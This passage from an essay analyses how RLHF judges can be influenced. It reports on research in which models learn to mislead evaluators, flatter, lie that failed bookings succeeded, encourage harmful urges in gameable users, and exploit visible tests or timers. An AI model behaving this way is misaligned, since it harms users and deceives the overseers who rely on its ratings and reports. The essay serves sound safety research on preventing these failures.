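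Anthropic's 2022 arrangement did not meet this condition because its crowdworkers rated answers to their own questions. A response that pleased the person asking therefore also pleased the judge. The crowdworkers may have cared less about the answers than someone with a real problem, which would have weakened this effect. Training on thumbs-up ratings removes even that protection, because the judge is a user with real wants and worries. When Williams and colleagues trained models this way on simulated users, the models learned to manipulate them.

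Training on one response at a time also kept later rewards from reinforcing earlier responses, as MONA does. InstructGPT therefore got no extra reward for using one response to prepare a user or rater for the next. But a single response of any length could still raise its own reward by influencing its rater.

Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper on changing preferences compares RLHF for language models to two of its objectives. RLHF resembles a "myopic" objective because it optimizes one response, and a "final reward" objective because people rate the response after reading it. The short horizon isn't enough because raters can reward a response that has already persuaded them, like Bob when he rated conspiracy theories only after they had persuaded him.

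### A judge that stays fixed for one round

PPO comes closest to the formal proposals in its use of a frozen reward model. The policy can't improve its score by changing that model, just as an agent judged by its current reward function can't gain by changing the function. The judgments used in DPO also stay fixed during a training run, because the raters made their choices beforehand.

A frozen judge can still be inaccurate. Ouyang and colleagues tested their reward models by splitting the contractors into five groups and training on four. The models correctly predicted contractors' choices 72.4% of the time in the training groups and 69.6% of the time in the fifth. Contractors agreed with one another in about 73% of comparisons. The reward models therefore predicted a contractor's choices about as well as another contractor would, which suggests they had learned little that was peculiar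 to individuals, though they would also have learned any weakness the contractors shared.

A policy can also exploit errors in the reward model that no rater would make. Anthropic's researchers split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained policies against one model while measuring them with the other. The two models agreed well until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher scores than the other, because the policy had begun to find responses that suited that particular fixed model.

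*RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains such errors. The reward model learns from an early policy's outputs, which are mostly mediocre, and becomes less reliable as the policy shifts toward responses the reward model rates highly. A common remedy is to collect rankings of the new policy's outputs, retrain the reward model on them and continue training the policy. This makes the reward model more accurate, but it also lets the policy influence its own judge through the outputs used for retraining.

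Hahm and colleagues show how that route can work without misleading anyone. They trained a model so that, when a prompt contained the words "can you", its better responses tended to include the word "AI". GPT-4.1 then ranked its responses by helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41.21% of the resulting pairs, the preferred response contained "AI" and the rejected one didn't, while the reverse was true in 0.12%. People who ranked responses the same way produced a similar imbalance, 36.05% to 1.31%.

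When Hahm and colleagues compared responses with similar content, GPT-4.1, the rater, preferred the one without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time. But a reward model trained on the rankings preferred the one with "AI" 76.9% of the time, and after further training against that reward model, the model used the word in almost every response. The raters had judged correctly, but the reward model still learned a false preference from the model's own outputs. The researchers deliberately created the correlation between "AI" and higher-ranked responses, so the experiment shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

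Within one round, each update depends only on the current reward model's score, so the policy has no incentive to influence its next judge, much as the TI-ignoring agent has no incentive to influence its next reward function. But developers also choose which models to keep and which settings to reuse. Carroll and colleagues warned in 2023 that, for recommender systems, this outer loop of retraining and tuning might favour manipulation that no single update rewards. The same could be true of chat models if developers keep whichever version raters like best.

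In InstructGPT, the policy's outputs had little influence on the reward model that judged them. Ouyang and colleagues say that the ranking and PPO steps can alternate indefinitely, but most of their comparisons came from models trained only by imitation. Anthropic's weekly updates gave the policy's outputs much more influence on the reward model.

### What comparisons cancel

Decoupled approval requires two independently sampled actions, one to take and one to ask the rater about. InstructGPT's PPO step sampled only one response, which the reward model scored. This was harmless in itself because a response can't alter a frozen network. But InstructGPT also lacked decoupling in the ranking step, where contractors could be influenced by the same responses they were rating.

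Rankings made up for some of this. If reading two responses puts a contractor in a good mood that raises both scores equally, the difference between the scores stays the same. A direct comparison cancels such a shift every time, while decoupled approval cancels it only on average.

Comparing two responses doesn't cancel influence that favours one of them. Suppose one response wrongly describes a drug as safe and scores 5, while another warns about its side effects and scores 7. If the first response persuades the contractor, the accurate warning looks like a mistake, and the scores might change to 7 and 5. By the reward model's formula, the chance that the contractor prefers the accurate response would then fall from 88% to 12%.

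This is a form of self-aggrandizing action, which Uesato and colleagues say breaks their guarantee. It may be worse than their example, because the misleading response also lowers the other response's score. But the influence can also go the other way, since a contractor who reads the warning may start to doubt the first response when they would not have doubted it on its own.

### How accurate was the approval?

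Agreement between raters is the most readily available evidence of their accuracy, but it is easy to misread. If two contractors each picked the better response with probability *q*, and made their mistakes independently, they would agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². Two people choosing at random would agree half the time. On these assumptions, the 72.6% agreement that Ouyang and colleagues measured would mean that each contractor was right about 84% of the time. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63% of the time, which would mean that each person was right about 76% of the time.

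These estimates fail if the raters make the same mistakes. For example, two contractors who are both misled by a confident tone will agree on the wrong judgement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) gives another reason to expect shared errors. Raters are usually paid workers in managed production systems, and their working conditions can change what they reward. If many raters work under the same conditions, their judgements may shift together, so each additional rater adds less information than an independent one would. The paper proposes this as a mechanism to test and does not claim to have found it in the training of any particular deployed model.

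The contractors also didn't know where a response would appear or what anyone would do with it. Ouyang and colleagues asked them to infer what the customer wanted, but acknowledge that they could get this wrong with only the prompt to go on. At one stage the researchers had them judge whether a response was potentially harmful, then dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. Approval in the formal sense requires that kind of forecast, so the contractors' rankings were probably closer to a judgement of the text's quality.

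Some errors came from the instructions to raters. During training, the researchers prioritized helpfulness to the user, but in the final evaluation they told raters to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness, which they said they really cared about. They also told raters to reward modesty about uncertain claims, and suspect that this taught the model to hedge too much. Asked what happens when a cannonball is fired at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that nobody could predict it accurately. Separating raters from users more fully would not have corrected this.

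Anthropic told its crowdworkers to reward only helpful and honest responses, but the researchers didn't expect them to check many facts. The crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work. Finding a dead link takes seconds, so subtler falsehoods must have been even more likely to get past them.

### When the proposal is already the action

Chat training with separate raters closely resembles human-in-the-loop approval, in which a person scores each proposal before the agent acts on it. In chat training, a contractor ranks a response before the finished assistant sends anything similar to a customer, so the contractor can mark down misleading responses before they harm a customer.

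In decoupled approval, a proposed action is harmless to read, because reading the sentence "rewrite the satisfaction file" doesn't rewrite the file. But a chat response has no separate description to judge, because the text is the action. A contractor who reads a misleading argument to judge it has already been exposed to it.

Rater separation and decoupling therefore protect against different things. Rater separation changes who judges, and decoupling changes which action the judge is asked about. For example, suppose Hugh asks an assistant for help with an essay he wrote. Flattery about the essay would sway Hugh but not a contractor rating the response, while a confident bluff would sway both.

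| Response | True quality | Rating by Hugh | Rating by a contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest advice | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Flattery | 5 | 5 + 4 = 9 | 5 |
| Confident bluff | 4 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 4 + 4 = 8 |

With Hugh as the judge, training favours flattery. With a contractor as the judge, flattery loses its advantage, but training then favours the bluff, the worst of the three responses. Decoupling with Hugh as the judge changes nothing in this example, because even if the assistant sent him the honest advice, he would have to read the flattery to rate it, and he would still give it 9.

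The contractor's 5 for flattery also depends on the contractor judging it by its true quality. InstructGPT's contractors had to guess what the customer wanted, and a contractor who thinks customers like praise might reward flattery on Hugh's behalf. Neither method addresses this problem, because it would come from the contractor's poor standard rather than from the action influencing its judge.

Decoupling would still help with effects that carry over from one response to another, such as a lingering good mood. A developer could use both methods by having contractors rate independently drawn queries, but this would not change the bluff's 8.

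One way to separate raters from the response would be to show them a neutral description of it instead, such as "praises the essay without mentioning its factual errors". Raters might be able to judge the response's approach from this description, but they could not tell whether its explanation is clear or its arithmetic right. The response could also influence whoever writes the description, and if the assistant writes it, the assistant could still influence the raters through it.

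When an assistant acts outside the conversation, judging an action is naturally separate from carrying it out. A rater can judge a command to delete files without losing any files, or a plan to book a flight before anyone pays for it. Rating such actions in advance is close to human-in-the-loop approval, although the wording of the proposal can still persuade the rater.

### How much the gaps matter

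The conditions that InstructGPT's training met arguably cover the most worrying incentives. The policy could not increase its reward by influencing a user over weeks, preparing a rater for the next question or altering the reward model during an update. It could still do so through the effect of a single text on a stranger, who had no stake in the answer and usually saw several alternatives side by side.

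The penalty for drifting from the imitation model also limits how far training can exploit that effect, but the limit depends on the penalty's weight, β, which the developer chooses. With only two possible responses, the policy that maximizes the PPO objective multiplies the original odds of choosing one over the other by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in their scores. Suppose the imitation model bluffs 1% of the time and the reward model scores bluffing 2 points higher. Training then raises the rate to about 7% with β = 1 and above 99% with β = 0.2.

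Some evidence suggests that training did not mainly teach persuasion. A separate group of contractors, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original raters did. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. In tasks where the answer should have come only from the supplied text, it made up information 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. These results count against the idea that raters had been rewarding confident but unfounded answers on a large scale. They are weaker evidence about PPO, because the improvement over GPT-3 includes the benefits of learning from human-written examples. The separate contractors' agreement is also limited evidence, because a response that misleads one group of raters may well mislead another.

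The opposing argument is that most of the conditions in the table that InstructGPT met concern the user and the future, while influence on a rater happens as the rater reads. Every ranking came from someone who had just read the responses, and the frozen reward model preserved those reactions and applied them to thousands of new responses. The proof for decoupled approval requires both independent queries and query-independent corruption, so meeting the other four conditions doesn't provide even a weaker version of its guarantee.

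The raters' errors are also systematic. Their approval is least accurate when they can't check whether a response is right, and that is when a response can gain most from sounding right. More comparisons would average out careless mistakes, but the reward model would learn more precisely any weakness that the raters share. A response whose manner wins over contractors may also win over users, even though no user rated it.

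Both arguments seem right about different kinds of influence. Separate raters protected against flattery, dependence and other effects that work only on the person asking, but they did little to stop a text that would mislead any reader. Training rewards such a text when sounding good raises its score more than being worse lowers it. In the example, the bluff gains 4 points from its tone and is 3 points worse than the honest advice, so it wins by 1. If a contractor checked the facts and cut the gain from tone to 2 points, the honest advice would win by 1. Replacing that contractor with another stranger who checks nothing would leave the bluff ahead.

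## What training did when a route to the judge stayed open

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF teaches models to give wrong answers confidently. They trained models with PPO on two tasks with known correct answers, then asked people to judge outputs from before and after training.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote code to solve a puzzle, and the code counted as correct only if it passed all of the puzzle's tests (34 on average).

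For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained against two reward models, one trained on people's evaluations of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers to their own prompts. For programming, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own. This rule's correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between evaluators.

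The judges were 35 people hired through Upwork, who had three minutes and access to the passage, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes and could run the code. They earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model had written an output.

| Reward in training | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
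|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so it measures how convincing the wrong outputs were. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, correctness improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often.

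The evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained models' work as the original models'. They used the full three minutes on reading both times, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds versus 540). Both reading models made up evidence, but the trained model's was more convincing. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow but passed the few tests the evaluators wrote.

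### A judge without the story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious flaws in the code for the reading experiments. The software cut each story off after a few hundred tokens (word fragments), so the model lacked the information it needed to answer about 86–88% of the questions. The reward models didn't see the story at all. On those questions, the model couldn't find the right answer and the reward models couldn't recognize it, so the model could only score higher by arguing more persuasively. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model learned to answer with the same letter about 98% of the time.

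Chandna and colleagues then corrected the setup for the general reward model. They used a newer base model that could take in the whole story, let it reason before answering, and gave the reward model the story too. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, while in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The missing text therefore doesn't explain the whole difference.

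The critique also has gaps. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the models in the other two settings. In the programming task, they found that the software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code. They didn't test whether fixing these problems would change the result. The original paper's first author told them that human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either, but those judges had other aids.

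The human evaluations are still some evidence, because the evaluators accepted more wrong answers after the training even though they could read the passage. But the reading experiments gave the model almost no reward for being right, so they are evidence about judges who can't check an answer and tell us little about how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading answers. In the one setting where Chandna and colleagues gave both the model and its judge the story, training favoured the truth.

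Some faults are hard for raters to notice even when there are no facts to check. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 respond to Reddit posts by people who were venting or seeking advice. Two clinically trained annotators marked where a response endorsed the poster's view of events, for example by agreeing about who was to blame. Three lay raters per response then looked for the same thing. By majority vote, they caught 18 of the 30 instances that both annotators had marked.

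In the larger set of responses, telling GPT-5.6 to answer as a close friend produced more endorsement than telling it to answer as a therapist, but lay raters found the two kinds of response about equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4).

These raters were judging replies to strangers, so they had no personal stake in hearing that the poster was right. Training on their ratings would have done little to encourage endorsement, but it would not have discouraged it either. The sample is small, the trained annotators agreed only moderately about endorsement, and Chi and colleagues did not train a model on the ratings.

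### When a model's outputs shape its judge

Hahm and colleagues' model learned to put the word "AI" in almost every response, and their further experiments separated two causes. The reward model had learned to give higher scores to responses containing the word, and the policy's better responses also tended to contain it.

To test the reward model's contribution, the researchers took two models whose better responses did not tend to contain "AI" and trained them against reward models fitted to the skewed rankings. The share of responses containing the word rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one model and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. A corrupted reward model was therefore enough to make the word more common, but the effect was much weaker than in the model whose better responses already tended to contain it.

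To test the policy's contribution, the researchers had the original model write up to 16 responses to each prompt and used independent reward models to select the best. These reward models scored text without "AI" higher when the content was otherwise similar. Even so, the selected responses contained the word more often as the number of candidates grew, because responses with the word were better in other ways. Replacing the judge would therefore not have solved this problem.

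Even a weak link with quality was enough. When responses containing "AI" were only slightly better, picking the best of 16 raised their share from 11.0% to 33.2%, but their share did not rise when they were no better. The effect also appeared when just 5% of the pairs in an otherwise ordinary preference dataset had "AI" in only the preferred response. In the same kind of selection experiment, Hahm and colleagues also amplified brand promotion, sexist claims and statements about self-preservation.

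By the fifth round of ranking and retraining, the use of "AI" was growing much more slowly. The best model from earlier rounds used the word in nearly every response, so the preferred and rejected responses in the new pairs usually both contained it, and the reward model learned nothing about the word from comparing them. Quality also improved more slowly. With two reward models designed to resist misleading patterns, the word appeared in at most 59% and 67% of responses, but the gains in quality were again smaller.

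Hahm and colleagues leave open whether such links between a habit and quality arise in normal training. Their training did not reward the model for skewing the rankings, so removing incentives to skew them would not have prevented the effect.

### When the user is the judge

The most extreme behaviour appeared when users rated the model. Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model that its developer had already trained to be safe, and used language models to simulate its users. In each round, the model talked with these simulated users, and the researchers trained it towards the conversations the users rated highest and away from those they rated lowest.

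| Setting | The user's situation | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants support for a harmful urge, such as taking drugs | To encourage the urge |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails | To say the booking worked, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | To leave out the risks, so that more users go ahead |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

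The assistant learned these behaviours within a few rounds. Each conversation in the therapy and politics settings contained only one response, so training on one response at a time did not prevent manipulation, as MONA's analysis predicts.

Most real users would not reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so Williams and colleagues also ran the therapy setting with a mixed population. Only some users were *gameable*, meaning the assistant could win good ratings from them by harmful means. A short background description of each user implied that gameable users were gullible or dependent and that the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage their harmful urges while responding properly to everyone else. The result did not depend on the descriptions implying gullibility.

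A small minority of gameable users is enough for training to reward encouraging harmful urges. Suppose 2% of users are gameable, and encouraging a harmful urge adds 4 points to a gameable user's rating and takes 4 points off anyone else's. Encouraging everyone changes the average rating by 0.02 × 4 − 0.98 × 4 = −3.84. Encouraging only the gameable users changes it by 0.02 × 4 = +0.08. The gain is small, but a model that can tell the users apart can get it without lowering anyone else's rating.

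Separate raters make such targeting much harder. Williams and colleagues point out that a model generally knows nothing about the paid rater who will score its response, so it can only exploit weaknesses common among raters. They note that raters who also converse with the model, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did in 2022, are an exception because these raters reveal things about themselves as they type.

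The harm was also hard to detect with standard tests. Training on user ratings often left scores on public sycophancy and toxicity tests unchanged, and scores showed no difference when 2% of users in the therapy setting were gameable. Problematic behaviour also increased in Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

All of these users were simulated, and some simulations favoured manipulation. In the advice setting, for instance, users who took the harmful option had a good experience and might then rate the assistant more highly. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, but argue that the results matter as long as a small fraction of real users would reward harmful behaviour.

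### Adding a veto

Williams and colleagues then kept the users' ratings but had another model, GPT-4o-mini, discard harmful conversations before each round of training. They tried giving it a plain instruction, a set of written principles, or a five-point harm scale with a strict cutoff. They also tried using the discarded conversations as examples of what not to do.

Filtering often reduced the harmful behaviour, but none of these versions was clearly the best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the assistant from claiming that failed bookings had worked. The assistant instead learned to discourage people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This was harder for the filter to detect as harmful.

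In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the assistant still learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones. This is probably because gameable users still supplied the reward for the conversations that passed the filter. Suppose responses range from 0 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful), the filter discards everything above 2, and a gameable user rates more harmful responses higher. The highest-rated response that passes the filter is then a 2, so training pushes the assistant towards it, whereas a separate rater who recognized the harm would prefer the 0.

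Mixing in ordinary safety training data worked even less well. It hardly reduced the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. But it did improve the model's scores on the public tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have concluded that the problem was solved.

### The GPT-4o update

A similar problem arose with real users in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began rolling it back three days later.

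The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift.

This is strong evidence that the problem can occur outside simulations, but weak evidence about how much user ratings contributed to it. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and its account doesn't compare versions trained with and without the thumbs ratings. The main reward signal had apparently limited sycophancy before the update, so combining judges can work if the users' ratings don't carry too much weight.

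Users' judgement also influenced the decision to release the model. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the users' response. This was the outer loop that Carroll and colleagues had warned about. The testers were closer to separate raters, and they noticed something even though nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy.

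In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. This should reduce the reward for advice that users come to regret. But it could also reward slower kinds of influence, as in the case of Bob and the conspiracy theories.

### Users' ratings beside another judgement

No published study appears to have compared users' scores with separate raters' scores for the same conversations. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Who's in Charge?*. They used automated classifiers to find conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, or in which a user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. Even the most common severe problem, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations they analysed.

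Among conversations users chose to rate, those the classifiers flagged as moderate or severe got a thumbs-up more often than average. A model trained on these ratings could therefore learn to produce more such conversations. However, the classifiers looked for particular risks and did not rate overall response quality. People who want validation may also be more likely both to have a flagged conversation and to enjoy it, so the higher ratings don't show that the risky content itself pleased users.

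A judge other than the user would not necessarily do better. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. On artificial prompts, it sometimes preferred the riskier response.

A separate rater may also know too little about the user. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) found that people who labelled the emotions in others' posts often disagreed with the writers' own labels. Agreement ranged from 0 to 0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A rater who misreads how upset someone is will have trouble judging whether a reply was comforting or reckless.

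### Agents that can reach their own tests

When an agent writes and runs code, its judge is often a set of test files that it can read or change. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, describes reports by the evaluation organisation METR that leading models exploited visible tests, used cached answers and manipulated the timer that measured their performance. A developer can block much of this by copying only the agent's finished work into a fresh workspace with the original tests and scoring files, and scoring it there. Changes the agent made to its own copy of the tests then don't affect its score. The finished code could still contain answers to tests the agent had seen, or interfere with the scorer while running, so the developer also needs hidden tests and a scorer that the code can't reach.

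### Rating with hindsight

Developers can give raters more information before asking for a score, though they can't undo the effect of reading a misleading response. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows raters a simulation of what happened after the user followed the advice. Without this, a rater has to predict how useful the advice will be, and the response can make that prediction too optimistic.

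Their method has four steps:

1. The assistant advises a user, who may be simulated.
2. The user makes a decision.
3. A *world model*, here a language model that predicts consequences, simulates the outcome.
4. The rater sees the outcome and then scores the assistant.

The assistant's claims must not influence the world model's account of the facts. A developer can ensure this by leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt. If an assistant falsely says that a television has an 8K screen, the customer may buy it, but the simulated television still lacks one. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate world model gives the assistant no reason to lie, because lying doesn't change the model's errors.

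Their main experiment used a shopping assistant that could see the features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. Buying nothing was worth 0 to the customer, and buying an unsuitable product was worth −1. Buying a suitable product was worth the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so paying $80 when $60 would have been enough was worth 0.75.

When Liang and colleagues trained the assistant on simulated customers' immediate ratings, satisfaction rose, but the average value to the customer fell below 0, meaning the average customer would have done better to buy nothing. In one case, the assistant claimed that two televisions had the 8K screen the customer needed, when neither did. Training with hindsight raised both satisfaction and value.

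They then had 200 people use one assistant or the other. The participants rated their assistant once after deciding what to buy and again after the buyers had learned whether their product met the requirement.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Later rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
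| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants' immediate ratings were indistinguishable, but their later ratings differed by more than a point. Because the same people rated the same conversations both times, this is good evidence that the immediate ratings were based on false expectations. However, the task was simple, the responses were prepared, and the requirement was easy to check. On a general sycophancy test, where lower scores are better, the differences were small. The score was 0.685 before training, 0.700 after training on immediate ratings, and 0.667 after training with hindsight.

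Hindsight feedback seems to conflict with MONA's rule that approval must not depend on real outcomes. Liang and colleagues use simulated outcomes, but these still depend on the user's decision, so the assistant can have an incentive to steer that decision.

Whether this matters depends on how an assistant could produce a good-looking outcome. In the shopping task, steering the customer to a cheap, suitable television is what the designer wants. In MONA's loan task, judging in hindsight would have rewarded the hidden signals about nationality. Hindsight therefore suits cases where the outcome is easier to judge than the advice and bad methods can't produce a good-looking outcome.

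The rater also has to see the relevant outcome. In the study with people, participants who bought nothing received no further information. If training worked the same way, an assistant could avoid correction by talking customers out of good purchases, much as the booking assistant learned to discourage travel.

Hindsight doesn't help either if the advice has changed how the user judges the outcome. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which users had acted on false beliefs that the assistant had validated, and most of these users still held the beliefs. Some users who had sent personal messages written by the assistant regretted it and said the messages didn't sound like them. Later ratings would capture the regret over the messages, but many of the users with false beliefs would presumably still give a thumbs-up.

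### Other explanations for mild behaviour

If a chat assistant trained with separate raters rarely manipulates anyone, the reason may be something other than the separation, such as the penalty for drifting from the starting model. That penalty limits how far training can exploit a judge's flaws. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that true reward falls predictably as a model moves away from its starting point during RLHF.

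The same flaw in a judge could cause an obvious problem under a weak penalty but not under a stronger one, as figures from Hahm and colleagues illustrate. Their model initially used "AI" in 19.4% of responses, and the reward model scored responses with the word 0.61 points higher on average when the content was otherwise similar. If we treat responses with and without the word as the only two kinds, the earlier formula for the PPO objective gives a final rate of about 31% with a penalty weight of β = 1, and about 99% with β = 0.1.

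Training may also stop before a model finds the judge's weaknesses. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a model trained on an evaluator's answers to questions about the model's solutions. Accuracy rose, levelled off, and collapsed only when the researchers continued training far beyond that point, as the model learned to make the evaluator answer "Yes" to wrong solutions. A shorter run would have made the evaluator look reliable. Including known correct answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

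Williams and colleagues expected more manipulation when they trained over conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was too unstable to produce much more harm than it had with one or two steps. The result is therefore weak evidence about what a better algorithm would do.

A third possibility is that the models had limited ability. Most of the models in these training experiments had about 7 or 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models at the time. They could manipulate simulated users, but a model that can't write a convincing bluff will behave mildly even if raters would reward one. InstructGPT's good results on truthfulness in 2022 are therefore weak evidence about more capable assistants trained in the same way.

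The judge does not cause every case of sycophancy. Studies disagree about whether training after the initial text-prediction stage causes it, and *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) attributes some of the disagreement to how researchers measure sycophancy. A common test counts how often a model changes its answer when a user objects. But a model that was 55% sure of its answer will switch more easily than one that was 95% sure, even if the objection shifts both equally. The paper finds that later training changes how sure models are of their answers far more than it changes how strongly a user's claim affects them.

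Sycophancy also covers several behaviours that may have different causes. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses separate tests for giving in to objections, siding with a user's stated beliefs and protecting a user's self-image. A model could start giving in to objections more often because it has become less confident, and could start protecting users' self-image more because raters like warm replies.

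A direct test of rater separation would have both the user and a stranger rate every response, then train one copy of the same model on the users' ratings and another on the strangers'. Both copies would need the same drift penalty and amount of training. If separation works as the causal analysis suggests, only the copy trained on users' ratings should learn to flatter individual users, but both should learn any bluff that neither group catches.
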